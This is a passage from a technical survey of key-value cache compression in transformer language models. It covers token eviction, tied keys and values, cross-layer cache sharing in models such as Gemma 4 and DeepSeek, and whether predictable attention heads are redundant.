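and keep the tokens with the highest scores. To estimate the probability, they run the model again with a reversed attention rule, under which each position attends only to later ones. The later tokens' keys and values come from the existing cache.

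This is a rough estimate, as they acknowledge. Language models learn to predict the next token from earlier ones, not an earlier token from later ones. The cached vectors of later tokens may also contain information about $x_i$, because the model computed them from a context that included $x_i$. That information is useful here because it stays in the cache after the software deletes $x_i$, but it also means the score doesn't measure how predictable the text itself is.

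Gould and van den Hengel tested the method on MATH500 with room for 512 tokens in the cache and a deletion step after every 256 new tokens. They compared it with keeping only the latest tokens and with H2O, which keeps the tokens that have received the most total attention. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Full cache | Latest tokens | H2O | Counter-causal surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
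| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.2 | 51.2 | 52.6 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.4 | 65.4 | 64.6 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 | 48.2 |

Surprise worked better than accumulated attention on three of the four models. The comparison may somewhat understate H2O's performance, because the version tested used recent keys in place of the real queries. On 90 older AIME problems, Qwen3-8B solved 45 with a full cache, 33 with counter-causal surprise and 30 with H2O. The difference between the last two is too small to mean much. All the methods did about equally well on Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers.

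Questions about very long conversations showed a clearer difference. With H2O and a small cache, two of the models sometimes repeated the question or cited irrelevant image captions. Gould and van den Hengel suggest that a fact mentioned once attracts little attention before anyone asks about it, so H2O deletes it early. The fact's surprise score would be high, because nothing later in the conversation makes it predictable.

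They also admit that the method can delete tokens needed for exact retrieval. Nearby words may make a token easy to guess, but a model that has to reproduce a passage word for word normally copies the token through attention. Once the token's key and value are deleted, the model has to infer it from what remains. If a model can guess each token of a 20-token passage with 95% probability, and the errors are independent, it reproduces the whole passage only 36% of the time. Gould and van den Hengel propose scoring whole phrases or sentences instead of single tokens.

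### Predicting the cache from next-token probabilities

Guessing can also run forwards. Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, starts from the fact that the weights and the text determine the cache completely. If the earlier cache is known, the only uncertainty about the next token's keys and values, across all layers and heads, is which token it will be. Writing $H$ for entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome, and $KV_i$ for all the keys and values of token $t_i$, this gives

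$$H(KV_i \mid KV_1, \dots, KV_{i-1}) \le H(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

At a perplexity of 10 to 20, the right-hand side is 3.3 to 4.3 bits. For a large model with 80 layers and 64 heads, Magarshak calculates that storing the cache at 3 bits per number would take about 914,000 times as much space.

To exploit this, Magarshak proposes to predict the next vector as the average over all possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them:

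$$\widehat{KV}_i = \sum_t P(t \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\; F(t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, t),$$

where $F$ gives the keys and values that token $t$ would have. The software would then store only the remainder. Computing $F$ for every word in the vocabulary would be far too slow, so Magarshak suggests using only the 20 or so most probable tokens.

However, a small entropy doesn't guarantee a small remainder. Suppose there are two candidate tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and one coordinate of the key would be 0 for the likelier token and 10 for the other. The predicted coordinate is 1, so the remainder is either −1 or 9, with a variance of 9. The entropy is only 0.47 bits, but software can store the key in so few bits only if it can compute both candidate vectors and record which one occurred. Computing them means running the model again, which requires only the token itself, so this amounts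 to the extreme case of KV-Direct, where only the text is kept.

Magarshak didn't test the proposal on a model and lists measuring the remainders as future work. The compression ratio is a theoretical limit, and nobody has shown that a usable method can come near it.

### Repeated text and redundant heads

Any transformer that processes repetitive text should produce similar vectors at different positions. In the first layer, the hidden state is the token's embedding, so within each head, all occurrences of a token have the same values and, before the rotation, the same keys, even in an untrained model. Deeper layers mix in context, so two occurrences stay similar only to the extent that their contexts are similar or the model ignores the differences.

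Whether tokens resemble one another does not depend on whether heads do. Two heads could read perpendicular directions of the hidden state, so that neither could replace the other, and each head would still store nearly the same vector every time a name appeared. If two heads were identical, either one would be fully redundant given the other, even in a text where no two tokens were alike.

The type of input also matters, as Hu and colleagues' results on video showed. In images, Hao and colleagues found that a patch on the edge of a sandwich or a cat's ear matched patches on similar edges elsewhere in the same image. To find out how much of the similarity comes from the input, researchers could compare the matches between keys and values with the matches between the hidden states that produce them, or repeat the search on text with little repetition.

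AnchorKV offers some evidence that heads differ in what they need beyond the repeated part. The eight key-value heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B share a limited number of corrections, so each head would receive 12.5% if their needs were equal. Some heads received 35% to 48% of their layer's corrections, while others in the same layer received less than 5%. The head with the largest share changed from layer to layer, and the shares also varied with the task.

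## Models trained without separate keys and values

Most of the experiments so far rebuilt, merged or deleted parts of a trained model's cache. Such a model learned with separate keys and values at every layer, so it may depend on details that a model trained differently would never have needed. Training a model without the separation tests more directly whether the separation is necessary. Developers have done this either by making a token's values equal to its keys or by making several layers use the same keys and values.

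### Values equal to keys

Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, trained language models with about 300 million and 1.2 billion parameters on about 10 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. In some models, each layer used one matrix for both keys and values. In others, each layer used one matrix for queries and keys, or one for all three. They also combined the shared key-value matrix with grouped-query and multi-query attention. The table shows perplexity on held-out text.

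| Design | Cache, relative to the ordinary model | 300M | 1.2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 100% | 5.11 | 5.00 |
| Keys = values | 50% | 5.27 | 5.13 |
| Queries = keys | 100% | 5.36 | – |
| Queries = keys = values | 50% | 6.41 | – |
| A quarter as many key and value heads | 25% | 5.15 | 5.03 |
| The same, keys = values | 12.5% | 5.32 | 5.16 |
| One key head and one value head | 6% (300M), 3% (1.2B) | 5.19 | 5.06 |
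| The same, keys = values | 3% (300M), 1.6% (1.2B) | 5.36 | 5.21 |

Tying keys to values raised perplexity by 3.1% in the smaller model and by 2.5% in the larger one. Tying queries to keys raised it by 4.9% and saved no memory, because the cache still has to hold both keys and values. Using one matrix for queries, keys and values raised perplexity by 25%.

Kayyam and colleagues suggest that tying keys and values may hurt larger models less. However, both sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model had about 8 tokens per parameter, compared with 33 for the smaller one. That difference could explain why tying hurt the larger model less.

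The tied models also have fewer parameters, 285 million instead of 306 million at the smaller size, but this explains little of the increase in perplexity. When the larger model has only one key head and one value head, tying the keys and values removes just 3 million of its 1,036 million parameters, yet perplexity still rises by 3.1%.

The table also shows that keeping keys separate from values mattered more for these models than having many key and value heads. At the smaller size, the model with one key head and one value head stores 128 numbers per token in each layer. The model with 16 tied heads stores 1,024, eight times as many, yet has higher perplexity. The tied model also has higher perplexity at the larger size.

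Kayyam and colleagues also compared the larger models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, where the tie lowered average accuracy from 36.40% to 35.99%. This is weak evidence that the tie is harmless, because guessing would score about 35%, and even a model that had lost most of its ability would probably not score much lower than that.

### What a tied head can still do

A head whose keys and values are equal can still use different features for finding a token and for moving its content. If the head has 64 coordinates, it can use 32 for matching and 32 for content, with queries that are zero on the content coordinates and an output matrix that ignores the matching coordinates. The head then behaves exactly like an ordinary head with 32 key coordinates and 32 value coordinates.

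Tying keys and values therefore limits the dimensions available to a head more than the functions it can compute. This is consistent with the comparison above, since each query head in the model with a single key-value head can use 64 numbers for matching and another 64 for content, while each tied head has 64 for both. An ordinary model with heads half as wide would be a useful control because it needs the same cache as the tied model. If the tied model did better than this control, some features would have to be useful for both matching and content.

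Kayyam and colleagues explain the small loss in performance differently. They report that in ordinary trained models, the key and value matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.42 for queries and keys and 0.31 for queries and values. The key and value matrices also have similar effective ranks, 687 and 702 out of 1,024. They take this as a sign that keys and values are redundant representations.

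A similarity of 0.73 allows large differences between the keys and values. If the hidden state varied equally in all directions, the best multiple of the keys would explain only $0.73^2$, or 53%, of the variance in the values. The effective ranks are even weaker evidence of similarity, because two matrices can have the same rank but depend on entirely different directions in the hidden state.

If the 0.73 comes from comparing the matrices entry by entry, it is also surprisingly high, because the coordinates of a head's values are so arbitrary. The measurement requires only the weights, so other researchers could easily repeat it on larger public models.

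A language model's tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the model uses the score for each pair in one direction only. This is a problem for the explanation for queries and keys. Kayyam and colleagues argue that setting $q_i = k_i$ breaks the directionality that language modelling needs, because it makes the score between two tokens the same in both directions. They acknowledge that language models use scores in only one direction when they explain why they tested a remedy for symmetry only on other tasks.

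A more likely difficulty is that every token matches itself strongly. The score of a token with itself is $\lVert k_i\rVert^2$, and no other key of the same length can score higher. For example, a verb would attend to itself at least as strongly as to its subject, unless the subject had a longer key. Kayyam and colleagues observed these large self-scores, but rescaling them brought no consistent improvement.

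The effect of tying matrices on performance also depends on the task. A small model that had to reverse lists of digits got 29.5% of positions right with one matrix for queries, keys and values, 51.0% with only keys and values tied, and 52.9% with ordinary attention. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the model with one matrix did best of six designs and ordinary attention did worst, but each design was run only once.

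### Gemma 4's larger models

Google has tied keys and values in much larger models. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12-, 26- and 31-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 4 reuse keys as values in their global attention layers, which can attend to the whole text. The other layers attend only to a window of recent tokens and keep separate keys and values. These local layers make up 50 of the 60 layers in the 31-billion-parameter model.

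The keys and values in the global layers are not quite identical. As Bainsla explains in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, the layer first multiplies the hidden state by the key matrix to get a vector $y$, and then computes

$$v = \frac{y}{\mathrm{rms}(y)}, \qquad k = R\,(w \odot v).$$

The value is the normalised vector. To get the key, the layer multiplies each coordinate of that vector by a learned scale $w$, then applies the rotary encoding $R$. For example, if $y$ is $(3, 4)$, its root mean square is 3.54 and the value is $(0.85, 1.13)$. With scales of 2 and 0.5, the key before rotation is $(1.70, 0.57)$.

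A linear probe could therefore predict a head's values from its unrotated keys with an $R^2$ of 1, as long as no scale is zero. The scales add little freedom, because the queries' own learned scales can change the scores in the same way.

The rotation applies to only 128 of the 512 coordinates in each head. The other 384 key coordinates differ from the value coordinates only by the fixed scale, so software can store 640 numbers instead of 1,024, or 37.5% fewer. When Bainsla checked, the common open-source programs for running Gemma 4 still stored both vectors in full. A prototype that stored the shorter version changed 2 of 432 final answers, which was within the variation between ordinary runs.

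On RULER with texts of 128,000 tokens, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scores 96.4, while its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, scores 66.0. Gemma 4's 50 local layers each have a window of 1,024 tokens, so together they could pass information along over at most about 51,000 tokens. Anything further back has to go through the layers with tied keys and values, so the high score shows that tied layers can support accurate retrieval. The scores don't measure how much tying reduces accuracy, because Google changed much else between the two generations.

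Gemma's tied heads also have 512 coordinates, while those of Kayyam and colleagues have 64. This gives Gemma's heads far more room to keep the information used for matching separate from the content.

### One stored vector with distinct keys and values

Equal keys and values are not the only way to store one vector instead of two. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced multi-head latent attention in 2024, in its DeepSeek-V2 model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVPath*, describe how it works. A layer computes one short vector $c$ for each token, the latent, and every head $m$ expands the normalised latent $\bar c$ with its own matrices:

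$$k^{(m)} = \bar c\,A_m, \qquad v^{(m)} = \bar c\,B_m.$$

The software stores only the latent and a small extra key, shared by all heads, that contains the token's position. Because $A_m$ and $B_m$ are separate, a head can use one part of the latent for matching and another for content, just as an ordinary head can use different parts of the hidden state.

Keys and values are still perfectly predictable from each other in this design. In the small models of Luo and colleagues, the latent has 128 coordinates, and the eight heads expand it into 512 key coordinates. Unless the key matrices are degenerate, those 512 numbers determine the latent and therefore every value in the layer. A probe would find an $R^2$ of 1 whether or not the heads used the same features in both roles.

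DeepSeek has since moved to a real tie. In the models that it describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each stored vector combines several tokens and serves directly as both key and value for all query heads. A difficulty arises because the rotary encoding applies to part of this vector. Ordinary values receive no rotation, but here the content that attention moves would depend on each entry's absolute position in the text. DeepSeek solves this by turning the output back by the position $i$ of the current token:

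$$\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, c_j R_j\Big) R_{-i} = \sum_j a_{ij}\, c_j R_{j-i}.$$

What a token receives from an earlier entry then depends only on the distance between them.

### Several layers with one set of keys and values

Two designs from 2024 introduced most of the ideas behind sharing between layers. Cross-Layer Attention, by Brandon and colleagues, divides the layers into groups of neighbours. Only the first layer of each group computes keys and values, and the others reuse them. With groups of $N$ layers, layer $\ell$ uses the keys

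$$K^{\text{use}}_\ell = K_{N\lfloor \ell/N\rfloor}$$

and the corresponding values, so groups of two halve the cache. Each layer still computes its own queries and can therefore attend to different tokens.

YOCO ("You Only Cache Once"), by Sun and colleagues, gives all layers in the upper half of the model the same keys and values, which come from the lower half. This also saves time, because the lower half produces every key and value that the upper half needs from a prompt, so the software can skip the upper half for all but the end of the prompt.

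Later designs give the upper layers more varied keys and values. In FusedKV, which Lin, Bai and colleagues presented in 2025, each upper layer mixes the bottom layer's keys with a middle layer's, using learned weights for every coordinate, and mixes their values the same way. A simpler version, FusedKV-Lite, skips the mixing and takes keys from the middle layer and values from the bottom layer. Its upper layers have no keys and values of their own, but a token's key and value still come from different hidden states. Kayyam and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the layers separate but not the keys and values within them. YOCO++, from 2026, keeps the common store of keys and values for the upper half but adds the bottom layer's keys and values to those of the other lower layers.

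In *DepthGraft*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these designs in a model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. They also tested their own design, in which the top third of the layers has no key or value matrices. Each of these layers instead mixes the keys and values from one layer in the bottom third and one in the middle third. In a 30-layer model, for instance, layer 25 would use the keys and values from layers 5 and 15. The table shows the average score on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

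| Design | Where reused keys and values come from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | no reuse | 42.38 |
| Cross-Layer Attention | neighbouring layer | 38.05 |
| YOCO | one middle layer | 43.33 |
| FusedKV | bottom layer and one middle layer | 45.64 |
| Copying, without gradients to the source | matching layer in the bottom third | 42.86 |
| Copying, with gradients to the source | matching layer in the bottom third | 45.30 |
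| DepthGraft | matching layers in the bottom and middle thirds | 47.56 |

In a trained model, neighbouring layers predict each other's keys best, but sharing a cache between them gave the worst results here. This may be partly because pairs of neighbours store only half of the full cache, while DepthGraft stores two thirds. But YOCO, whose upper half has no cache of its own, did slightly better than ordinary attention. High predictability in a trained model is therefore a poor guide to which layers should share a cache in a new one.

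### How sharing changes what the sources learn

Qin and colleagues attribute the gains to training. When layer $\ell$ reuses the values of an earlier layer $s$, the gradient for those values has two parts:

$$\nabla V_s = A_s^\top E_s + A_\ell^\top E_\ell.$$

Here $A$ contains a layer's attention weights and $E$ the gradient with respect to its attention output. The second part comes directly from the later layer, so the source learns to produce values that are useful to both layers. Keys also receive a second gradient, but it passes through the softmax, where raising one token's attention weight lowers the others.

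The two copying experiments in the table test this idea well, because the trained models compute their keys and values in the same way. The experiments differ only in whether the top third of the layers could influence the layers it copied from. Allowing this raised the average from 42.86 to 45.30.

The version without these gradients matters more for the question of redundancy. The top third of the layers had no keys or values of their own, and the layers that supplied them were not directly trained for how the top third would use them. The model still did as well as the ordinary one. Qin and colleagues conclude that the keys and values of deep layers are redundant. More precisely, deep layers can learn queries, output matrices and feed-forward networks that work with keys and values from much lower layers.

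In the same study, Qin and colleagues suggest why keys become more concentrated than values, which shared inputs alone could not explain. In an ordinary model, the effective rank of the keys fell during training while the effective rank of the values rose. They argue that the softmax favors the few key directions that separate relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. Values don't compete in this way, so the model gains by spreading content over more directions. Distant sharing strengthened both trends. This explanation is plausible, but the fact that the ranks changed as scores improved doesn't show that the rank changes caused the improvement.

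DepthGraft also outscored ordinary attention by 0.75 to 3.7 points in the other models that Qin and colleagues trained. After further training on longer texts, the 16-billion-parameter model with DepthGraft scored 82.4 on a selection of RULER tasks at 32,000 tokens, and the ordinary version scored 76.2. A constraint on the cache can improve a model, so a tied model that matches an ordinary one may have lost something useful and gained something else that offsets the loss.

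### Small updates from layer to layer

Luo and colleagues let every layer have its own keys and values but force most of their content to come from the layer below. The bottom layer stores a full key and a full value for each head. Every later layer computes a short update $\delta_\ell$ from its hidden state, expands it with a learned matrix $U_\ell$ and adds it to the previous key:

$$k_\ell = k_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell\, U_\ell.$$

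Values follow the same rule. The software stores only the first vector and the updates. AQUA-KV also predicts each layer from the one below and stores what the prediction misses, but it has to learn a map between the arbitrary coordinates of two layers that are already trained. A KVPath model can learn to use compatible coordinates from the start of training.

The models in the main test had 98.7 million parameters, 12 layers, and heads with 64 coordinates. With updates of 16 coordinates, a model stores 1,920 numbers per token instead of 6,144. The table gives the average perplexity on four text collections at a length of 2,000 tokens.

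| Model | Cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | 100% | 30.94 |
| Cross-Layer Attention | 51% | 30.49 |
| KVPath, added updates | 33% | 30.05 |
| KVPath, rolling updates | 33% | 30.91 |

In the rolling version, each layer drops the oldest 16 coordinates of every key and value and appends 16 new ones. Luo and colleagues also trained this version with 606 million parameters, and it reached a perplexity of 18.35, compared with 18.69 for ordinary attention. They didn't test the more successful version at that size.

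The amount of new information per layer hardly affected perplexity, which averaged 28.78 over three text lengths with updates of 8 coordinates, 28.85 with 16 and 28.59 with 32. Ordinary attention averaged 29.78, so even the smallest updates gave lower perplexity with about a fifth of its cache.

Two other changes may have contributed to these results. Luo and colleagues adjusted the width of the feed-forward networks to keep the total number of parameters equal, so designs with fewer attention parameters have wider feed-forward networks. More importantly, every layer of the compressed models still computes full keys and values for the latest 32 tokens and uses the restricted versions only for earlier tokens.

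This local window lets the compressed models represent a token one way while it is recent and another way once it is distant, which the ordinary model cannot do. Luo and colleagues also added the window to Cross-Layer Attention, which normally has none. This may explain why Cross-Layer Attention beat ordinary attention here but did much worse in the test by Qin and colleagues. Testing an ordinary model with separate projections for recent and distant tokens would show how much of the gain comes from the window.

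### Sharing in current models

Google shares keys and values between layers in the two smallest versions of Gemma 4, E2B and E4B, which do not tie keys to values. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* states that 20 of the 35 layers in E2B and 18 of the 42 in E4B use shared keys and values. According to an online article on the architecture, *Gemma 4* (2026), these are the last layers of each model. They reuse the keys and values of the nearest earlier layer of the same type, local or global.

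*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters that goes much further. The first two of its 40 layers read only a window of recent tokens, and the other 38 also read from stores that cover the whole text. Only four layers create such a store. Three are in the lower half, and each of their stores serves a group of six layers. The fourth store serves all 20 layers of the upper half and, as in YOCO, comes from the hidden state at the end of the lower half.

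For each token, the model selects up to 512 entries from a store, and 30 of the 38 layers even reuse an earlier layer's selection. They can still weight these entries differently because every layer has its own queries. Sharing and 4-bit storage together reduce the stores to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses.

Every layer still computes its own keys and values for a window of the last 128 tokens. DeepSeek stores these at 8 bits because they are more sensitive to rounding. The model's success therefore shows that layers can share keys and values for distant text, but not that they could share them for the last few sentences, which provide much of the information about grammar and immediate meaning.

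The model performs better than its predecessor, but it is also larger and was trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing. The controlled experiments used much smaller models, with up to 1.2 billion parameters for tied keys and values, 0.6 billion for KVPath and 16 billion for DepthGraft.

### Why retraining answers a different question

These results show that a model can do without much of the separation between keys and values, and between layers, but an ordinary model may still use it.

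Suppose an attention head finds tokens by a feature $a$ and moves an independent feature $b$. Its key is $a$ and its value is $b$, so a probe that predicts the value from the key has an $R^2$ of 0. Replacing the value with the key after training would break the head, because it would then move $a$ instead of $b$. But a new model trained with tied keys and values could do the same job by storing the pair $(a, b)$ as both key and value, matching only on the first coordinate and passing on only the second.

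The tied model still separates matching from content, but through its queries and output matrices. Its success does not show whether $a$ and $b$ were redundant in the original model, and in this example they were uncorrelated.

The same holds for sharing keys between layers. When a model is trained this way, an upper layer can adjust its queries to a lower layer's keys, and lower layers can learn to store what the upper layers will need. Ordinary training encourages neither, so each layer's queries fit only its own keys. This is why two layers of a finished model can fail badly when made to share one set of keys, as they did in *BellowsKV*, while a model that shares keys from the start of training works well.

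A worse result after retraining is also hard to interpret. The 3% increase that Kayyam and colleagues measured shows only that training on 10 billion tokens, with heads of 64 coordinates, did not produce an equally good substitute for separate keys and values. Wider heads or longer training might have removed the difference.

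## Whether predictable heads are redundant heads

Shutova and colleagues suggested that predictable keys and values may point to redundant attention heads. This idea concerns ordinary models, so models trained with shared keys and values can't settle it. It depends on a chain of four claims:

1. Other cached vectors predict a head's keys and values.
2. The head's vectors therefore contain little new information.
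3. The head therefore does little that other heads don't do.
4. The model could therefore do without the head.

The probe experiments support the claim that a head's keys and values can be predicted. It is also roughly true that a predictable head adds little new information when $R^2$ is close to 1, but most measured scores are lower and leave a sizeable share of the variance unexplained. The case for calling such a head redundant is weaker, because even a perfectly predictable head can do something that other heads don't.

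### Same information, opposite attention

Suppose that $x$ is 1 if a token is the subject of a sentence and 0 otherwise, and that $y$ does the same for the object. Head 1 stores the key $(x, y)$ and head 2 stores $(y, x)$. A probe that swaps the two coordinates predicts either head's keys from the other's with an $R^2$ of 1. Now let both heads have the query $(4, 0)$, and leave out the division by $\sqrt{d}$:

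| Token | Key in head 1 | Score | Attention | Key in head 2 | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, $(x, y) = (1, 0)$ | (1, 0) | 4 | 98% | (0, 1) | 0 | 2% |
| Object, $(x, y) = (0, 1)$ | (0, 1) | 0 | 2% | (1, 0) | 4 | 98% |

Suppose head 1 finds the subject and head 2 finds the object. Software could discard head 2's keys and rebuild them exactly from head 1's, but if it removed head 2 altogether, the model could no longer find the object.

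The heads behave differently here because they apply the same query to swapped keys. If head 2 had the query $(0, 4)$ instead, both heads would attend to the subject. A probe between keys gives the same score in both cases because it does not use the queries.

With grouped-query attention, several query heads share identical keys. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that each layer of LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which process text and images, has 28 query heads but only four key heads and four value heads. Each group of seven query heads therefore uses the same keys, but each head computes its attention weights from its own queries. If one head has the query $(4, 0)$ and another has $(0, 4)$, each puts 98% of its attention on a different token.

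The evidence that trained query heads use this freedom is mostly indirect. *Grouped Query Experts* (2026) presents a model that chooses which query heads in a group to run for each token, which would have little purpose if the heads in a group always did the same thing. The models that Kayyam and colleagues trained with a single key head and value head per layer did almost as well as ordinary ones, which suggests that query heads with identical keys can still do different things. However, *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) argues that attention patterns become less diverse as more query heads share a key head.

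### What explained variance leaves out

When the prediction is imperfect, $R^2$ measures the residual by its variance. This variance can differ from how much the residual matters to attention, for at least three reasons.

Softmax cancels any vector that all keys in a text share, such as the constant bias in Qwen's keys. *SageAttention* (2024) describes keys in general as the sum of a large part that all tokens share and a small part that differs between them.

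Adding the same vector to every key doesn't change $R^2$. But the keys in a text may also share a component that differs between texts, for example with the language or topic, and these differences do count towards $R^2$. Suppose the average key of a text has a variance of 3 across texts, and keys vary around their text's average with a variance of 1. A probe that predicts only the text's average has an $R^2$ of 0.75, but it gives every token in a text the same key, so a head can't use these keys to attend to one token more than another, except by distance if the model uses rotary encoding. Subtracting each text's average before computing $R^2$ would remove this effect.

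A shift in the values does not cancel in this way. As *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) notes, adding a vector $c$ to every value adds exactly $c$ to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to 1.

Another reason is that a few extreme tokens can contribute much of the variance. The most common are attention sinks, which are tokens, usually at the start of the text, that receive a lot of attention despite having little meaning. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer in which the first token's hidden state suddenly becomes very large. After that layer, the hidden state points in nearly the same direction whatever the text, so each later layer computes a very similar key for it in every text. A probe can easily predict such a key without capturing anything about the text.

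The first token's effect on $R^2$ depends on text length. If its key is five times as far from the average as a typical key, it contributes 25 times as much squared distance. That is 11% of the total in a text of 200 tokens, the average length in *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models*, but 0.3% in the sequences of 8,192 tokens that Shutova and colleagues used.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a small total error can hide a large error outside the dominant direction. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rebuild a model's internal vectors from a small number of features. In DINOv2-base, an image model, a single direction accounted for 96.2% of the variance, and the autoencoders missed just 1.3% of the total. But nearly all of that error was in the remaining 3.8% of the variance, so they missed about a third of everything outside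 the dominant direction. In versions of the model with registers, which are extra tokens that absorb the extreme values, the largest direction held only about 4% of the variance, and the error rates with and without it were almost the same. Normalisation makes keys and values less vulnerable to this problem than raw hidden states, but they are still worth checking for it.

Extreme tokens can also matter out of proportion to their share of the variance. Shutova and colleagues normally left the first four tokens uncompressed. When they compressed these tokens too, perplexity rose from 7.03 to 7.15, a larger increase than when they removed the value predictor for the whole text.

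Finally, the small part of a key that a probe fails to predict may be what a head needs to choose between two candidates. Suppose a tenth of a text's tokens are names, half of them "Anna" and half "Bob". The first key coordinate is 10 for a name and 0 for other tokens. The second is 1 for Anna, −1 for Bob and 0 for other tokens. A probe that predicts the first coordinate perfectly and always gives 0 for the second has an $R^2$ of 0.99, because the first coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second only 0.1.

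A head that attends to Anna might have the query $(1, 3)$. With the true keys, Anna scores 13 and Bob scores 7, so if each occurs once, Anna gets 99.8% of the attention the two receive. With the predicted keys, both score 10 and get half each. The head can still attend to names, but it no longer favors Anna over Bob. A similar error may explain the losses that Khalaf and colleagues measured when a model had to pick one item out of many similar ones.

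### Removing heads

Researchers can measure a head's contribution more directly by removing it and testing the model. In 2019, teams led by Paul Michel and Elena Voita both found that models could lose many of their heads with little damage. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an early test on a translation model with 48 heads. When the researchers removed one head at a time, quality dropped substantially for only 17 of them. By repeatedly removing the heads with the smallest effects, they eliminated 79% of the heads, and translation quality stayed within 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. Some of the dispensable heads had easily interpreted attention patterns, so a clear pattern doesn't prove that a head is important.

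Many heads are therefore dispensable on a given test, but *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that the same heads can matter on another. Removing 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL improved its perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, by 0.92, though Chowdhury had also used WikiText-103 to select the heads, which favours this result. The same removal reduced the number of memorised training passages that the model could reproduce by 91.5%.

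Image models also contain heads that a particular task doesn't need. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) describes a method for improving the image representations of CLIP, which matches images with text. The method switched off 31% of the heads in the smallest model and 40% in the largest.

Removing one head at a time can also make heads look less important than they are, because other heads may compensate. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which help a model copy earlier text. If "Anna Smith" occurred earlier and the model has just read "Anna" again, an induction head attends to "Smith". The researchers gave models random blocks of tokens twice and measured how much better the models predicted the second copy than the first. In GPT-2-large, replacing the outputs of the five strongest induction heads with their averages removed only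 3.6% of this improvement.

Doing the same to 184 of the model's 720 heads, a group in which copying heads were concentrated, removed the whole benefit. But it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 120, so the damage went far beyond copying. Intervening on random groups of the same size removed 20% to 24% of the benefit. The small effect of intervening on the first five heads therefore suggests the model had backups for them, and doesn't show that they were inactive.

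A head may also be dispensable for a reason unrelated to how predictable its keys and values are. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes much of the redundancy in language models to heads that put nearly all their attention on the first token. Such a head adds almost the same vector at every position, whatever the other tokens' keys and values are. The model might therefore lose little without the head, even if those keys and values were completely unpredictable.

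Whether a head is predictable is therefore a separate question from whether the model can do without it. Researchers could test whether the two are correlated by comparing each head's $R^2$ with the damage from removing it, both alone and together with its likely backups. The reconstruction losses in *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* don't measure this damage, because every head with rebuilt keys and values still ran with its own queries and output matrix.

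### Agreement on which tokens matter

Heads or layers with redundant functions should attend to similar tokens, and neighbouring layers do so to a considerable extent. *BellowsKV* ranks the tokens in each layer by importance, based on the attention they receive, and compares the rankings of neighbouring layers. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.76 and 0.80. In the same models, however, the keys and values of neighbouring layers had cosine similarities close to zero. This is consistent with the reverse of the swapped-key example, in which vectors that look unrelated can lead to similar attention if the queries differ in a way that compensates.

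But a correlation over all tokens can be high simply because, across layers, most tokens receive little attention and sinks receive a lot. The layers may still differ on the few tokens that matter for a particular question. Summing attention over all heads also hides differences between them. If one head attends to the subject and another to the object, a second layer in which the two heads swap targets has the same token ranking.

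*BellowsKV* also tests requiring four layers to keep the same tokens. With the same share of tokens kept, selecting tokens separately for each layer retained 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points more of the original score. Part of this gap may come from the shared latent, since separate selection used each layer's exact cache. With the same amount of memory, shared selection did better, by 5.3 to 6.6 points at about 16 times compression, because sharing a latent allowed four times as many tokens to be kept.

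Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *IndexMem*, likewise report that the most important tokens overlap partly between nearby layers. One version of their method shares each set of importance scores across four layers and still performs well. But they changed the training procedure at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much the sharing itself reduces accuracy.

Yang and colleagues removed a quarter of the cache and measured performance on RULER. A standard method for scoring tokens reached 89.2. Averaging the scores over all layers lowered this to 81.4, but leaving layers with nearly uniform scores out of the average raised it to 89.7. They explain that a few layers may score the critical tokens much higher than other tokens, and that averaging them with less selective layers shrinks this gap. Layers can therefore agree on many tokens without being equally good at finding the critical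 ones.

To find out what an individual head looks for, we have to consider its queries and keys together. Apart from the rotary encoding and scaling, its score for two tokens is

$$h_i W_Q W_K^\top h_j^\top,$$

so the product $M = W_Q W_K^\top$ determines which features the head compares. Changing the coordinates of the keys and adjusting the queries to match leaves $M$ the same. In the swapped-key example, the two heads have different products, even though their keys contain the same information.

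Qasim and colleagues measured the effective rank of these products, defined as the number of directions needed to reach 90% of the sum of squared singular values. For Gemma 3-4B, they report about 70 out of a possible 256, which they call the median in one place and the mean in another. The means for SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B were 21 and 20 out of 64. Three of the 136 Gemma heads they examined had an effective rank of 10 or less, including one in the first layer with an effective rank of 1.

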